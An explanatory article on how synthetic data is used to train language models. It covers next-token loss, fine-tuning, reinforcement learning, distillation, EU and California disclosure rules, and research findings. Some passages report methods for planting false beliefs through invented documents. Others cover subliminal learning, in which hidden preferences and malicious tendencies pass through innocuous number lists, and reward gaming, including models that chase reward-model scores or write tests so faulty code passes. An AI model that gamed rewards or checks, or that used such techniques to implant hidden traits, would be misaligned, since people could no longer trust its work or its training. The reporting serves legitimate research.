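# Synthetic training data for language models: generated problems, simulated users, self-play and AI feedback

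## How a language model is trained and what a training record contains

Synthetic data is training material that people or programs create rather than collect from the world. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it usually comes from another language model. That other model may write example answers for the model in training to imitate, invent questions, play the person asking them, or grade the replies. Researchers call all of this synthetic data, though they disagree about where the term stops applying, and these practices have quite different effects on the model in training.

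### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word splits into several. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", in which a typical tokenizer keeps "beautiful" and "summer" whole but splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Byte pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches the size the engineers chose.

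Given some tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Training uses the same machinery on text that already exists. At each position the training program looks up how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a penalty, the loss:

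loss at position t = −log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because each token is the right answer for the tokens before it.

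### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain the model, starting from random weights and training it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This can take months for a large commercial model. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but it only continues documents. Given a customer's complaint, it might continue with a helpful reply or with more complaints, since web pages contain both. *Training Pipeline*, a set of lecture slides from Calvin University, says this is partly because clear examples of someone following an instruction are rare on the internet.

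Supervised fine-tuning supplies those examples. Developers collect conversations that contain good answers and continue training on them with the same loss as in pretraining. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training (everything that happens after pretraining), Lambert gives typical settings. Each update averages over about 256 sequences, compared with one or two thousand in pretraining, and the step size is 10 to 100 times smaller. A thousand to ten thousand good examples can be enough for a narrow domain, while general-purpose recipes use around a million prompts.

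Reinforcement learning needs no example answer. The model writes its own answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is called the reward, and one complete attempt, either a single answer or a whole conversation, is called a rollout. Papers call the model being trained the policy. The method is attractive because, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, it is typically easier to see whether an output is good than to write a good one.

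The reward can come from a checker, a program that runs the model's code against tests or compares its result with a known answer. Many qualities, such as tact, have no such test, and for these developers often train a separate reward model on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a model that gives each answer a score, under the assumption that

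P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives near certainty. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. When developers train against a reward model they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, because the scores are a stand-in for human judgment and a model that chases them far enough will find answers that score well and read badly.

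In practice the stages blur, and developers run many rounds of scoring, filtering and retraining.

### The four parts of a record

The unit of material in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is a record. The usual notation has a prompt x and an answer y. Splitting the user's words off from the prompt, as u, and adding the judgment r makes it possible to ask of each part who or what produced it. An invented record from an airline's customer service looks like this:

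| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task (x) | The model is to act as the airline's support agent. It can look up bookings and issue refunds. Rules: if the airline cancels a flight, the passenger gets the full fare back; if the passenger cancels a basic ticket, she gets nothing. Booking K7QX2M: Dana Reyes, Lisbon to Berlin, basic ticket, €240, cancelled by the airline the day before departure. |
| User's turns (u) | "I want my money back for the Berlin flight." Then, after the agent has asked for a reference: "K7QX2M. I took the train in the end." |
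| Answer (y) | The agent asks for the booking reference, looks the booking up, issues a refund of €240 and writes: "The airline cancelled this flight, so you are due the full fare. I have sent €240 back to your card." |
| Judgment (r) | 1, because a checker found exactly one refund of €240 on this booking. Any other outcome would score 0. |

Ms Reyes's mention of the train is misleading because it sounds as if she simply decided not to fly. An agent that relies on her words instead of the booking will refuse her. The agent also is not told what the customer knows or which outcome is correct.

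Before fine-tuning, a program joins the task, the customer's messages and the agent's replies into one long sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each speaker begins and ends. The model could learn to predict all of it. Developers usually prevent that with a loss mask, a list of ones and zeros as long as the sequence:

loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 1 for tokens in y and 0 for tokens in x and u. The zeros remove the penalty for failing to predict what Ms Reyes would type, but her messages are still among the "earlier tokens" that the model reads before each reply, so they shape what it learns to write in response. An oddly worded complaint in the data teaches the model how to answer such complaints rather than how to write them. When a conversation has several replies, Lambert writes, the model can be trained on every reply or only on the last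 one. In the second case, the agent's request for a booking reference is also masked, and the model reads it only as context.

The judgment plays a small part in fine-tuning. Developers can use it to keep the conversations that scored 1 and discard the rest, but training raises the probability of every token in the answer of each record they include.

In reinforcement learning, r plays a much larger role, and the record starts without an answer. Developers store the task, a way to produce the customer's messages and a way to compute the reward, and the model writes the answer during training. Suppose the model attempts the refund case eight times, and three attempts end with the right refund. The average reward is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below. Training then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the successful attempts and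 lowers it for those in the failed ones, roughly in proportion to these gaps. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that van Duijn and colleagues describe, works this way, with some rescaling. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the gaps are zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

Training on rollouts is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from text it has just produced. Fine-tuning on transcripts from human agents or another model is off-policy. The distinction matters most in long conversations. Off-policy transcripts show how a competent agent continues a conversation that has been handled competently so far, but the trained model will eventually make a mistake, perhaps by misreading the booking. It must then continue from a conversation unlike any in its training data, where a second mistake is more likely.

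In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert uses a result from research on imitation to show how fast this can grow. If a learner errs on at most a fraction ε of steps while it stays in situations its teacher would have reached, its expected total loss over L steps can grow in proportion to εL². If the learner practises on its own attempts, and the teacher corrects it in the situations it reaches, the growth falls to εL. The loss over a conversation ten times as long could then be a hundred times as large in the first case and ten times as large in the second. Lambert presents this as an analogy for language models, whose loss does not divide neatly into right and wrong steps.

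### The same record with one part artificial

Every part of the refund record could come from real people and events. The airline would take the case from its files, Ms Reyes would type her own messages, an employee would answer her, and a supervisor would grade the result. A model can now do any one of these jobs.

A language model might invent the cases used in training. Developers ask it for variations on a cancelled flight, such as a passenger who cancelled the trip herself, an airline that dropped only one of two legs, or a refund that somebody has already paid. The model can produce thousands of these, and people can then play the customers. Clumsy wording in a case does little direct harm, because the model being trained only reads it. But if the invented policy leaves it unclear whether the passenger is due a refund, the reward will be arbitrary however well the checker works.

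In other records, the case is real but a model writes the customer's messages. This simulated user receives a private brief (the airline cancelled, you took the train, give the reference only when the agent asks for it) and writes Ms Reyes's side of the conversation. The loss mask normally covers these words too. For fine-tuning, the developers could use her real messages from the transcript instead. Reinforcement learning makes that difficult, because the agent's replies differ from one rollout to the next. If the agent asks which card she paid with, and nobody asked her that in the original conversation, the transcript holds no reply. A model can supply one immediately and costs less than a person.

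A model can also write the agent's reply. The mask does not cover the reply, so in fine-tuning the trained model learns to reproduce it token by token, including any mistakes. If the reply promises the money within three days when the airline takes seven, the trained model learns to promise three days. Using replies from a stronger model is one form of distillation. It is less clear that "synthetic data" is the right name for replies that the trained model wrote itself, as in any rollout.

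The remaining part of the record is the score, which comes from a second model, the judge. It reads the finished conversation and rates whether the agent refunded the right amount, explained why and stayed polite. The judge's own words don't have to appear in the text the model is trained on, but the score can still pass the judge's biases to the model. If the judge gives slightly higher marks to long apologies, training will make the agent's apologies longer, even though the data the developers started with contains none that are too long.

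Developers often replace several parts at once. Van Duijn and colleagues give a small example in which a model invents a weather service and a user who wants to know whether to take an umbrella to Leiden. A second model calls the service, receives a simulated forecast and answers the user. A verifier then checks that the call was well formed and that the answer fits the forecast, and only conversations that pass go into the training set. In self-play, the model being trained or copies of it fill more than one of these roles.

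### Why developers turned to artificial data

The plainest reason to use models instead of people to produce training data is money. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs from one dollar to ten dollars or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. The price of human labour stays roughly flat, while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling. Models are also much faster, so a team can change its instructions, regenerate the data and retrain without hiring anyone. Earlier models wrote and judged too poorly for these advantages to help. In Lambert's account, the approach became workable for post-training only with models of the class of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

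Pretraining has already used much of the human-written text that is public and easy to collect. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a 2024 projection with a median date of 2028 for when the public stock will be fully used. Privacy and copyright restrict what developers can take from the remaining text.

For some tasks, no training records exist. An airline may have millions of emails exchanged with customers but no example of a software agent looking up a booking, noticing that it does not quite match the customer's story, and issuing the right refund. Its employees did this by clicking through screens, and the emails record only what they wrote afterwards. Developers need the whole sequence of tool calls, results and decisions to train an agent, so if nobody has recorded one, they have to create it.

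## Definitions of synthetic data and the cases on which they disagree

### From confidential records to language models

Statisticians used the term "synthetic data" long before developers of language models did. A census office holds records that researchers want to analyse, but it has promised confidentiality to the people in them. Deleting the names is not enough, because someone who knows a woman's age, occupation, postcode and number of children can often identify her record. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed in the *Journal of Official Statistics* that agencies publish artificial records in place of the confidential ones.

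His method borrowed from how statisticians handle unanswered survey questions. The office collects answers from a sample and fits a statistical model to them. It then treats everyone outside the sample as a person whose answers are missing, and fills these in with random draws from the model. It takes a new sample from the completed population and publishes that sample, in which none of the answers came from a real person. The office repeats this process several times so that researchers can compare the files and see how much their results depend on the random draws.

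Such files are useful only to the extent that they resemble the originals. If an extra year of schooling goes with €1,500 more income in the real data, a researcher should find roughly the same difference in the artificial data. The files will lack any pattern that the statistician left out of the model, and a researcher who looks for it will wrongly conclude that it does not exist. However, the office does not want any record to resemble an identifiable person.

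Engineers who train robots and self-driving cars also use "synthetic data" to mean the output of simulators, where there is often no dataset to copy. A simulator can show a child stepping out between parked cars, which cameras seldom record, and it can label every pixel correctly because the program put the child there. Engineers show such events far more often than they happen. The images don't have to look like photographs. In a technique called domain randomization, engineers give simulated objects random, unrealistic colours and textures so that the vision system learns to rely on shape instead. The trained system still has to work in the real world, and engineers call its loss of performance there the sim-to-real gap.

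Developers of language models have moved further still from Rubin's aim. Suppose that the airline with the refund agent receives ninety emails about lost luggage for every difficult refund. A faithful artificial copy of its inbox would keep that ratio and reproduce its employees' mistakes at the usual rate. The developers want many examples of difficult refunds, all handled correctly and written as tool calls, which no employee ever produced. The generated replies therefore should not resemble the existing ones, but the customers' messages still should, since an agent trained only on tidy paragraphs may do badly with customers who write less carefully.

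Synthetic datasets have grown quickly. Lambert reports that Stanford Alpaca, an early set of chat examples from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a set of reasoning examples from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. That is roughly 200 tokens per prompt for Alpaca and more than 8,000 for OpenThoughts 3, mostly because reasoning models write out their working at length.

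### Four definitions

*Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Szpruch, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Society, defines the term as data generated with a purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm to solve one or more data science tasks. Much of the report is about privacy, but the definition does not require a real dataset to start from, so it covers simulator output as well as Rubin's census files.

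Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data for an AI model that comes "in some part" from another AI model. He calls this definition "very broad", and it includes even a long human conversation with one model-written sentence. The uses he lists span all of post-training, where models write prompts and answers, label preferences and verify results.

The third definition comes from a Californian law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training data. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses seed data to create artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". This is close to Rubin's idea because it starts from existing data and requires the artificial data to resemble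 it, though only in some characteristics. Developers must say whether they used such a process and may add what the data was for.

The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form for this summary. Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data that the provider created, or had others create, for training "directly on the outputs of another AI model". It expressly includes distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, but excludes the use of AI to clean data or to enrich it, for example with depth maps or text descriptions of images.

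Two of the reasons in the notice help to explain this wording. First, on competition grounds, companies may want to know whether somebody has distilled their public model into another. Second, without section 2.5, a provider could evade disclosure by training one model on sources it would rather not name, training a second model on the first one's outputs, and reporting only the second. On the form, providers are therefore asked to name the generating models that are on the market and, for other models, to describe the training data in general terms where it is known and needed.

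Section 2.5 covers only data that the provider made or commissioned, so it leaves out model-written text that a crawler picks up from the web. The provider reports that text with the rest of the crawl. Under Lambert's definition, the same text is synthetic whether or not the developer knows it is there.

### Seven test cases

In the following table, a plain "yes" or "no" means that the definition's wording settles the case. "Probably" marks an interpretation, and "unclear" means that a reasonable reader could answer yes or no.

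| Case | Royal Society | Lambert | California | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records sampled from a model fitted to a census | Yes | Probably no | Yes | Probably no |
| Puzzles written by an ordinary program | Probably yes | No | Probably no | No |
| A web page rephrased by a language model | Unclear | Yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| A human question with a model's answer | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
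| Human-written answers ranked by a model | Unclear | Yes | Probably no | Probably yes |
| A model's own attempts, scored by a unit test | Unclear | Probably no | Unclear | Probably no |
| Simulated user turns that the model reads but never learns to reproduce | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Probably yes |

No case has a yes in all four columns. The term "synthetic data" comes from the census records, yet on an ordinary reading they fall outside two of the definitions. Few people would call a fitted regression an AI model, and the office may have no plan to train an AI model on the records.

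The puzzles are entirely artificial. A short program picks some numbers, puts them in a word problem and computes the answer. No AI model is involved, so the puzzles are not synthetic data under Lambert's definition or the European template's. There are also no seed data, unless the program's sentence patterns count as seeds. The puzzles fit the Royal Society's definition well, since the program is a purpose-built algorithm.

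The Royal Society column's verdicts on the other five cases depend on the meaning of "purpose-built". A general-purpose chatbot was not built to produce training data, but a developer could argue that the chatbot and a carefully written prompt together form a purpose-built generator. Nearly all the uncertain verdicts in the column become yes if that argument is right and no if it is wrong. This mattered little in 2022 because few people were using general-purpose chatbots to make training data.

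Rephrased web pages are hard to classify because a model can change a page a little or a lot. Correcting the spelling is cleaning, which the European template excludes, while turning the page into twenty questions and answers creates a new text. The template does not classify the cases in between, such as summaries, translations and simplified versions. Its example of image descriptions is also awkward. If developers use the descriptions to train a model to describe images, that model learns to reproduce another model's words token by token, which is about as direct as training on outputs can be.

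A human question paired with a model's answer is the standard case of distillation in today's loose sense. (In the older technical sense, Lambert explains, a student model learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, and the teacher may not have to write any text.) Whether the answer counts as synthetic data under California's statute depends on what the seed data are. If the seed is the question, the answer may not qualify, because it need not share the question's statistical characteristics and a good answer often won't. But the seed could also be the text the answering model was trained on. The statute gives some support to this second reading, because it describes generative AI as able to produce content that emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data. On that reading, almost everything a generative model writes is synthetic, including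 the model's own attempts and the simulated user's turns.

In the ranking case, people wrote every word and a model only ranked the answers. Whether the ranking belongs in section 2.5 of the European template can depend on how developers use it. If they turn it into a reward, it is AI feedback, which the template names. If they use it to discard the worst half of the answers and fine-tune on the rest, it looks much more like data cleaning.

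A model's own attempts are machine-written text, and a great deal of recent training depends on them. They probably fall outside both Lambert's definition and the template because of the word "another". The model that wrote them is the model in training, and a unit test is not an AI model. This distinction is fragile, because developers who generate attempts with last month's version and train this month's version on them are arguably using another model, even though the data is nearly the same.

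The simulated user's turns probably belong in section 2.5, although the loss mask covers them and one could argue that the model never trains "directly" on them. The template counts AI feedback even though a model trained with it does not learn to reproduce it either, so "directly" can hardly mean "token by token".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Developers can easily answer California's question without revealing much. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, as it read in August 2026, answers it in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's first documents in January and describes Anthropic's as more structured, with an explanation for each item the statute lists. Anthropic's document lists synthetic data as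 one general category of training data, alongside public information, third-party data, and data from users and human evaluators. Neither company identified a specific dataset.

Both answers seem to meet the law's requirements, since stating the purpose of the synthetic data is optional. But the public learns very little from them. It is unclear what counts as seed data, so a "yes" could refer to rephrased web pages, millions of distilled answers or both. Most other developers had posted nothing that Goodwin could find by mid-January, and xAI had sued California's attorney general, arguing among other things that the law forces companies to give up trade secrets without compensation.

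The European summaries were slow to appear. The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could enforce it only a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found five summaries published by 12 January 2026, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five, a file that accompanied Microsoft's Phi-4, lacked the official title, but they included it because its structure resembled the template.

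They scored each summary section by section. They considered Hugging Face's summary for its small model SmolLM3 a good effort overall, but gave its section on synthetic and other data 60% for transparency and 0% for usefulness. The summary lacked the field for models on the market that were used to generate data, and gave that information in the field for models not on the market. The Phi-4 file received about 9% for transparency and 0% for usefulness.

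Enforcement led to many more public summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group that includes Blankvoort and Pandit, counted 39 on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and criticised unclear language, including in the parts on synthetic data. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

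The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that the lab thinks should have one. The number of missing summaries was previously 20, and the increase may partly reflect stricter counting, because the lab said in August that it planned to count closely related models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately. The highest grades go mostly to small or open projects. OpenAI's summaries receive C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while Anthropic's receive C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

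Even so, the European form has led to more disclosure than the Californian one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) lists GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family as generators of synthetic data. OpenAI dated it 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on sale in Europe and three days before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI has therefore disclosed that its models write training material for their successors. Both documents also state, in identical words, that specialised internal and third-party models supply examples where real data is scarce, for instance in particular languages or formats. Neither document gives quantities or separates the questions a model wrote from the answers it wrote.

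The form also calls for a link to the summary of each generating model, so that a reader can trace synthetic data back to the human text behind it. OpenAI gives no such links for Astra's generators, and GPT-5.6 Sol is on the lab's list of models without a summary. A reader can therefore trace Astra's synthetic data back only one step, to the models that generated it.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives kinds of model (speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models) in the space for the names of generating models. It also states that unreleased Anthropic models produced some of the data. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab marks the summary down for not listing them. A transcript of a recording is arguably enrichment, like the image descriptions that the template excludes, so Anthropic may be reporting more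 than it has to by including speech-to-text models. According to OpenAI's summary for Astra, audio enters the training data partly as transcripts, but the section on synthetic data does not mention transcription. People may have written those transcripts, or OpenAI may have read the exclusion differently from Anthropic, and the two summaries can't be compared on this point without knowing which.

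### Four questions to ask of any practice

A better definition would not cure this, because a yes or no cannot tell a distilled answer from a simulated customer. Four questions can:

1. Which part of the record is artificial: the task, the user's turns, the answer or the judgment?
2. What produced it: an ordinary program, another model, or the model in training?
3. Does training teach the model to reproduce it?
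4. What outside check does it meet, meaning a test that the generator does not control, such as a known result, a real record or a person's judgment?

The seven cases come apart as follows when developers use them in the usual way.

| Case | Artificial part | Producer | Reproduced? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | The whole record | A statistical model | Only if someone trains a model on them | The confidential originals |
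| Program-written puzzles | The task and its known answer | An ordinary program | The puzzle, usually no; the answer, only in fine-tuning | The rules of arithmetic or logic |
| Rephrased web page | The text | A language model | Yes | The original page, if anyone compares the two |
| Human question, model's answer | The answer | Another model | Yes | None, unless developers add one |
| Ranked human answers | The judgment | A language model | No | People's own rankings of a sample |
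| The model's own attempts | The answer | The model in training | Successful attempts become more likely, failed ones less | The unit test |
| Simulated user turns | The user's turns | A language model | No | Conversations with real users |

The last two questions matter most for how a mistake affects the trained model. If an answer used for fine-tuning falsely promises a refund within three days, the model learns that false promise unless a check removes the record first. When a simulated customer makes the same claim, the agent may learn something useful from correcting her, if the score rewards the correction.

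The independence of a check also depends on where it comes from. An engineer's unit test can expose a misunderstanding in the model's code, but if the model writes both the code and the test, it can repeat the misunderstanding in the test, and the faulty code passes.

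## Answers and documents written by a model

When people speak of synthetic data for language models, they usually mean text that one model wrote and another learns to reproduce, mistakes included.

Developers produce synthetic answers and documents in four main ways. They collect a stronger model's answers to a set of questions, have a model rephrase existing web pages, or have it invent whole documents, such as a textbook chapter or a news report. They also have the model in training answer each question many times, then keep the good answers and train it on them. What the trained model can learn depends on where the content comes from. A rephrased page takes its facts from a human author and only its wording from the model, while an invented document takes both from the model. A model in training could already write its own answers, so anything new it learns from them has to come from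 the filter that selected them.

### Training on a teacher's text

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers uses the ordinary next-token loss. If s is the question and u the teacher's answer, with tokens u₁ to u_J, the student's loss is

loss = −Σⱼ log p(uⱼ | s, u₁ … uⱼ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability. To see what this pushes the student towards, take a single position and average over all the tokens the teacher might have written there. Write q(z) for the teacher's probability of token z. The average loss is

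−Σ q(z) log p(z) = −Σ q(z) log q(z) + Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)]

The first sum on the right is the teacher's entropy, which training the student cannot change. The second is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Training on enough teacher text therefore minimises the forward KL, as Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Distillation in the older technical sense minimises this divergence directly, using the teacher's probabilities.

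The word "forward" is needed because the KL divergence changes when the two models swap places. Suppose the airline's agent has written "You will have the money within" and must choose a number of days. Refunds take seven days, so "seven" and "ten" are true and "three" is false. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Teacher (q) | Student (p) | Forward KL: q log(q/p) | Reverse KL: p log(p/q) |
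|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| ten | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| three | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 1.48 |
| Total | | | 0.60 | 1.25 |

Most of the forward KL comes from "ten", a good continuation to which the student gives too little probability. Nearly all of the reverse KL comes from "three", the false promise. Both totals would be zero if the student matched its teacher perfectly. A smaller student can't, so its errors depend on which KL it is trained to minimize. Training on the forward KL pushes it to cover everything the teacher might write, which can give too much probability to continuations that are unlikely under the teacher. With the reverse KL, the student concentrates on a few of the teacher's likely continuations and drops the others.

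### On-policy distillation

A worst case shows why the errors of a student that has only copied transcripts can grow with the square of the length. Let the student slip with probability ε at each token, and suppose that a slip spoils everything after it. A slip at the first token of an L-token reply spoils L tokens, a slip at the second spoils L − 1, and so on, so the expected number of spoiled tokens is at most

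ε × (L + (L − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εL²/2

If a student slips at a rate ε of once per 10,000 tokens and does not recover, a reply of length L = 1,000 tokens contains an average of 50 spoiled tokens. If the student recovered immediately after each slip, the average would be εL, or 0.1.

On-policy distillation applies to text the remedy from research on imitation, an algorithm called DAgger, in which a teacher corrects the learner's own attempts. The student writes the reply, and the teacher reads it and computes, at every position, how likely it would have been to write the same token. The training signal for the token aₜ is

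Aₜ = log q(aₜ | s, earlier tokens) − log p(aₜ | s, earlier tokens)

In the refund example, "three" gets −3.69, "seven" gets +0.18 and "ten" gets +1.36, so training lowers the probability of "three" and raises the other two. Averaged over the tokens the student writes, this signal is the negative reverse KL, so training on the student's text instead of the teacher's also changes the divergence from forward to reverse KL. A teacher scores every token, whereas a checker gives the agent one score at the end of the conversation. Because the teacher also scores the tokens that come just after a mistake, the student practices recovering, which is how DAgger reduces the growth of the loss from order εL² to order εL.

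As Lambert writes, the bound is only an analogy for language models, and its assumption that one error ruins everything after it is too pessimistic for most prose. Better evidence for the newer forms of distillation is that developers have adopted them for leading models, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

On-policy distillation usually requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, because the teacher has to score the student's exact tokens. Lambert gives this as part of the reason the method does well within a company's own family of models, where several teams can each train a specialist, for instance in mathematics or code, and then distil all the specialists into one student. A company at the frontier has no stronger teacher, but it can make one by giving its own model extra information. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly in this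 way. A judge checks the model's coding attempts for common bugs and inserts a hint wherever it finds a bug. The model with the hint then serves as the teacher for the model without it.

### The model's own answers, filtered

The filtering method needs no teacher at all. The model answers a question many times, a checker or a judge picks the acceptable answers, and the model trains on those with the usual loss. The target is the model's own distribution, restricted to answers that pass:

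q(y | s) = p(y | s) / P(pass | s) for answers y that pass, and 0 for the rest

As the formula shows, the method moves probability from failures to successes without requiring the model to write in another style. But it can only use correct answers the model produces, and it often misses rare ones. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, eight attempts include a correct answer only about 8% of the time, and 64 attempts about 47%. The training set therefore fills up with questions that are already easy for the model, unless developers cap the number of answers they keep for each question.

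The filter also lets through anything it doesn't check. If it checks only the €240 refund, it will pass a reply that also promises the money in three days.

### Rephrased and invented documents

Pretraining needs far more text than anyone could check answer by answer. To increase the supply, developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose or as questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the options so far, based on more than 1,000 language models trained at Meta on natural web text, rephrased text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these.

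Models trained on rephrased text alone learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. With a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds natural text, models reached the same loss on held-out text five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text varied with model size and the amount of data but settled at around 30%. Training on textbook-style text alone gave notably higher loss in many domains, especially when there was little of it. Larger generators did not reliably write better training data than models of about 8 billion parameters. This makes sense for rephrasing, because the source page already contains the facts and the generator only has to write clearly.

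The result strongly supports mixing synthetic text with web text, but only weakly supports replacing web text altogether. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, summarise it as a trade-off between variety of wording and variety of meaning. Rephrasing varies the wording but adds little variety of meaning. Other developers use web text to make more specialised data. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, a system that turns pretraining text into datasets for mathematical reasoning.

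Studies of text classifiers have found similar results, although the models they used are old. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025) report in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* that a classifier trained on 3,000 human-labelled examples was 88% accurate at labelling film reviews as positive or negative, while one trained on 6,000 examples from GPT-3 was 76% accurate. In a separate study with GPT-3.5, adding 100 generated examples to 100 real ones raised scores by 3 to 26 percentage points, depending on the task. With 1,000 real examples, the gain from generated ones was under 5 points, and on some tasks there was none. Variety mattered most when there was no real data. Sending the same prompt thousands of times gave the most repetitive data and, on several tasks, the worst classifiers. Asking the model for a list of topics and then for an example on each often gave the best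 classifiers.

Some invented documents are meant to change what a model believes or how it behaves, so they need not match the real world. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described a method for changing beliefs in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). A developer writes a short account of a world in which some false claim is true, for example that an airline pays refunds in gold coins. A model lists the kinds of document that such a world would contain (news reports, forum posts, a page of the airline's terms) and writes thousands of them. The student then trains on these as though they were web pages. Students came to treat most of the claims as true in later conversation, though the method worked least well for very implausible claims. Tice and colleagues applied a similar idea to character in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They added documents about well-behaved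 AI systems to the pretraining data and found that the resulting models chose harmful actions less often.

### Style and ability

Early in 2023, many groups hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning small open models on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters thought the fine-tuned models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed little improvement from the fine-tuning, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge, and the raters had been judging the style.

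That finding is now partly out of date. Lambert writes that distillation from stronger models now gives better answers than most human writers can provide at scale, and developers routinely use it to transfer skill in mathematics and code. Part of the difference is probably that a short chat reply shows the student model only the conclusion, whereas a long reasoning example shows the working, so a student that imitates it practises the skill itself. The earlier finding still applies to answers that state facts without showing where they came from. A student can copy the tone of such answers on any subject, but it learns the facts only for the subjects in the data.

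### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case in which student models acquired something that, unlike style, nobody could see in the training text. They named this subliminal learning.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and then asked it only to continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers. The researchers then trained a student model on the remaining lists. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, it named owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. The effect also appeared when the training data was code or written-out reasoning, and it extended to malicious tendencies. It did not appear when teacher and student came from different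 base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues explained mathematically why the shared base model matters. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the preference for owls. On any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by roughly JΔ, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of the outputs to the weights. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, the squared length of JΔ, which cannot be negative. To a first approximation, then, training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers never moves it away from the teacher's weights and usually moves it closer. The argument fails when the base models differ, because their sensitivities also differ.

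The argument assumes a teacher with altered weights, but in most of the experiments the teacher is only given an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the second case with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. They measured the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher's activations. Nearly all of the transfer disappeared when they removed this shift while the teacher was writing numbers, and it returned when they applied the shift without the instruction. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector could not make the model favour the animal, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

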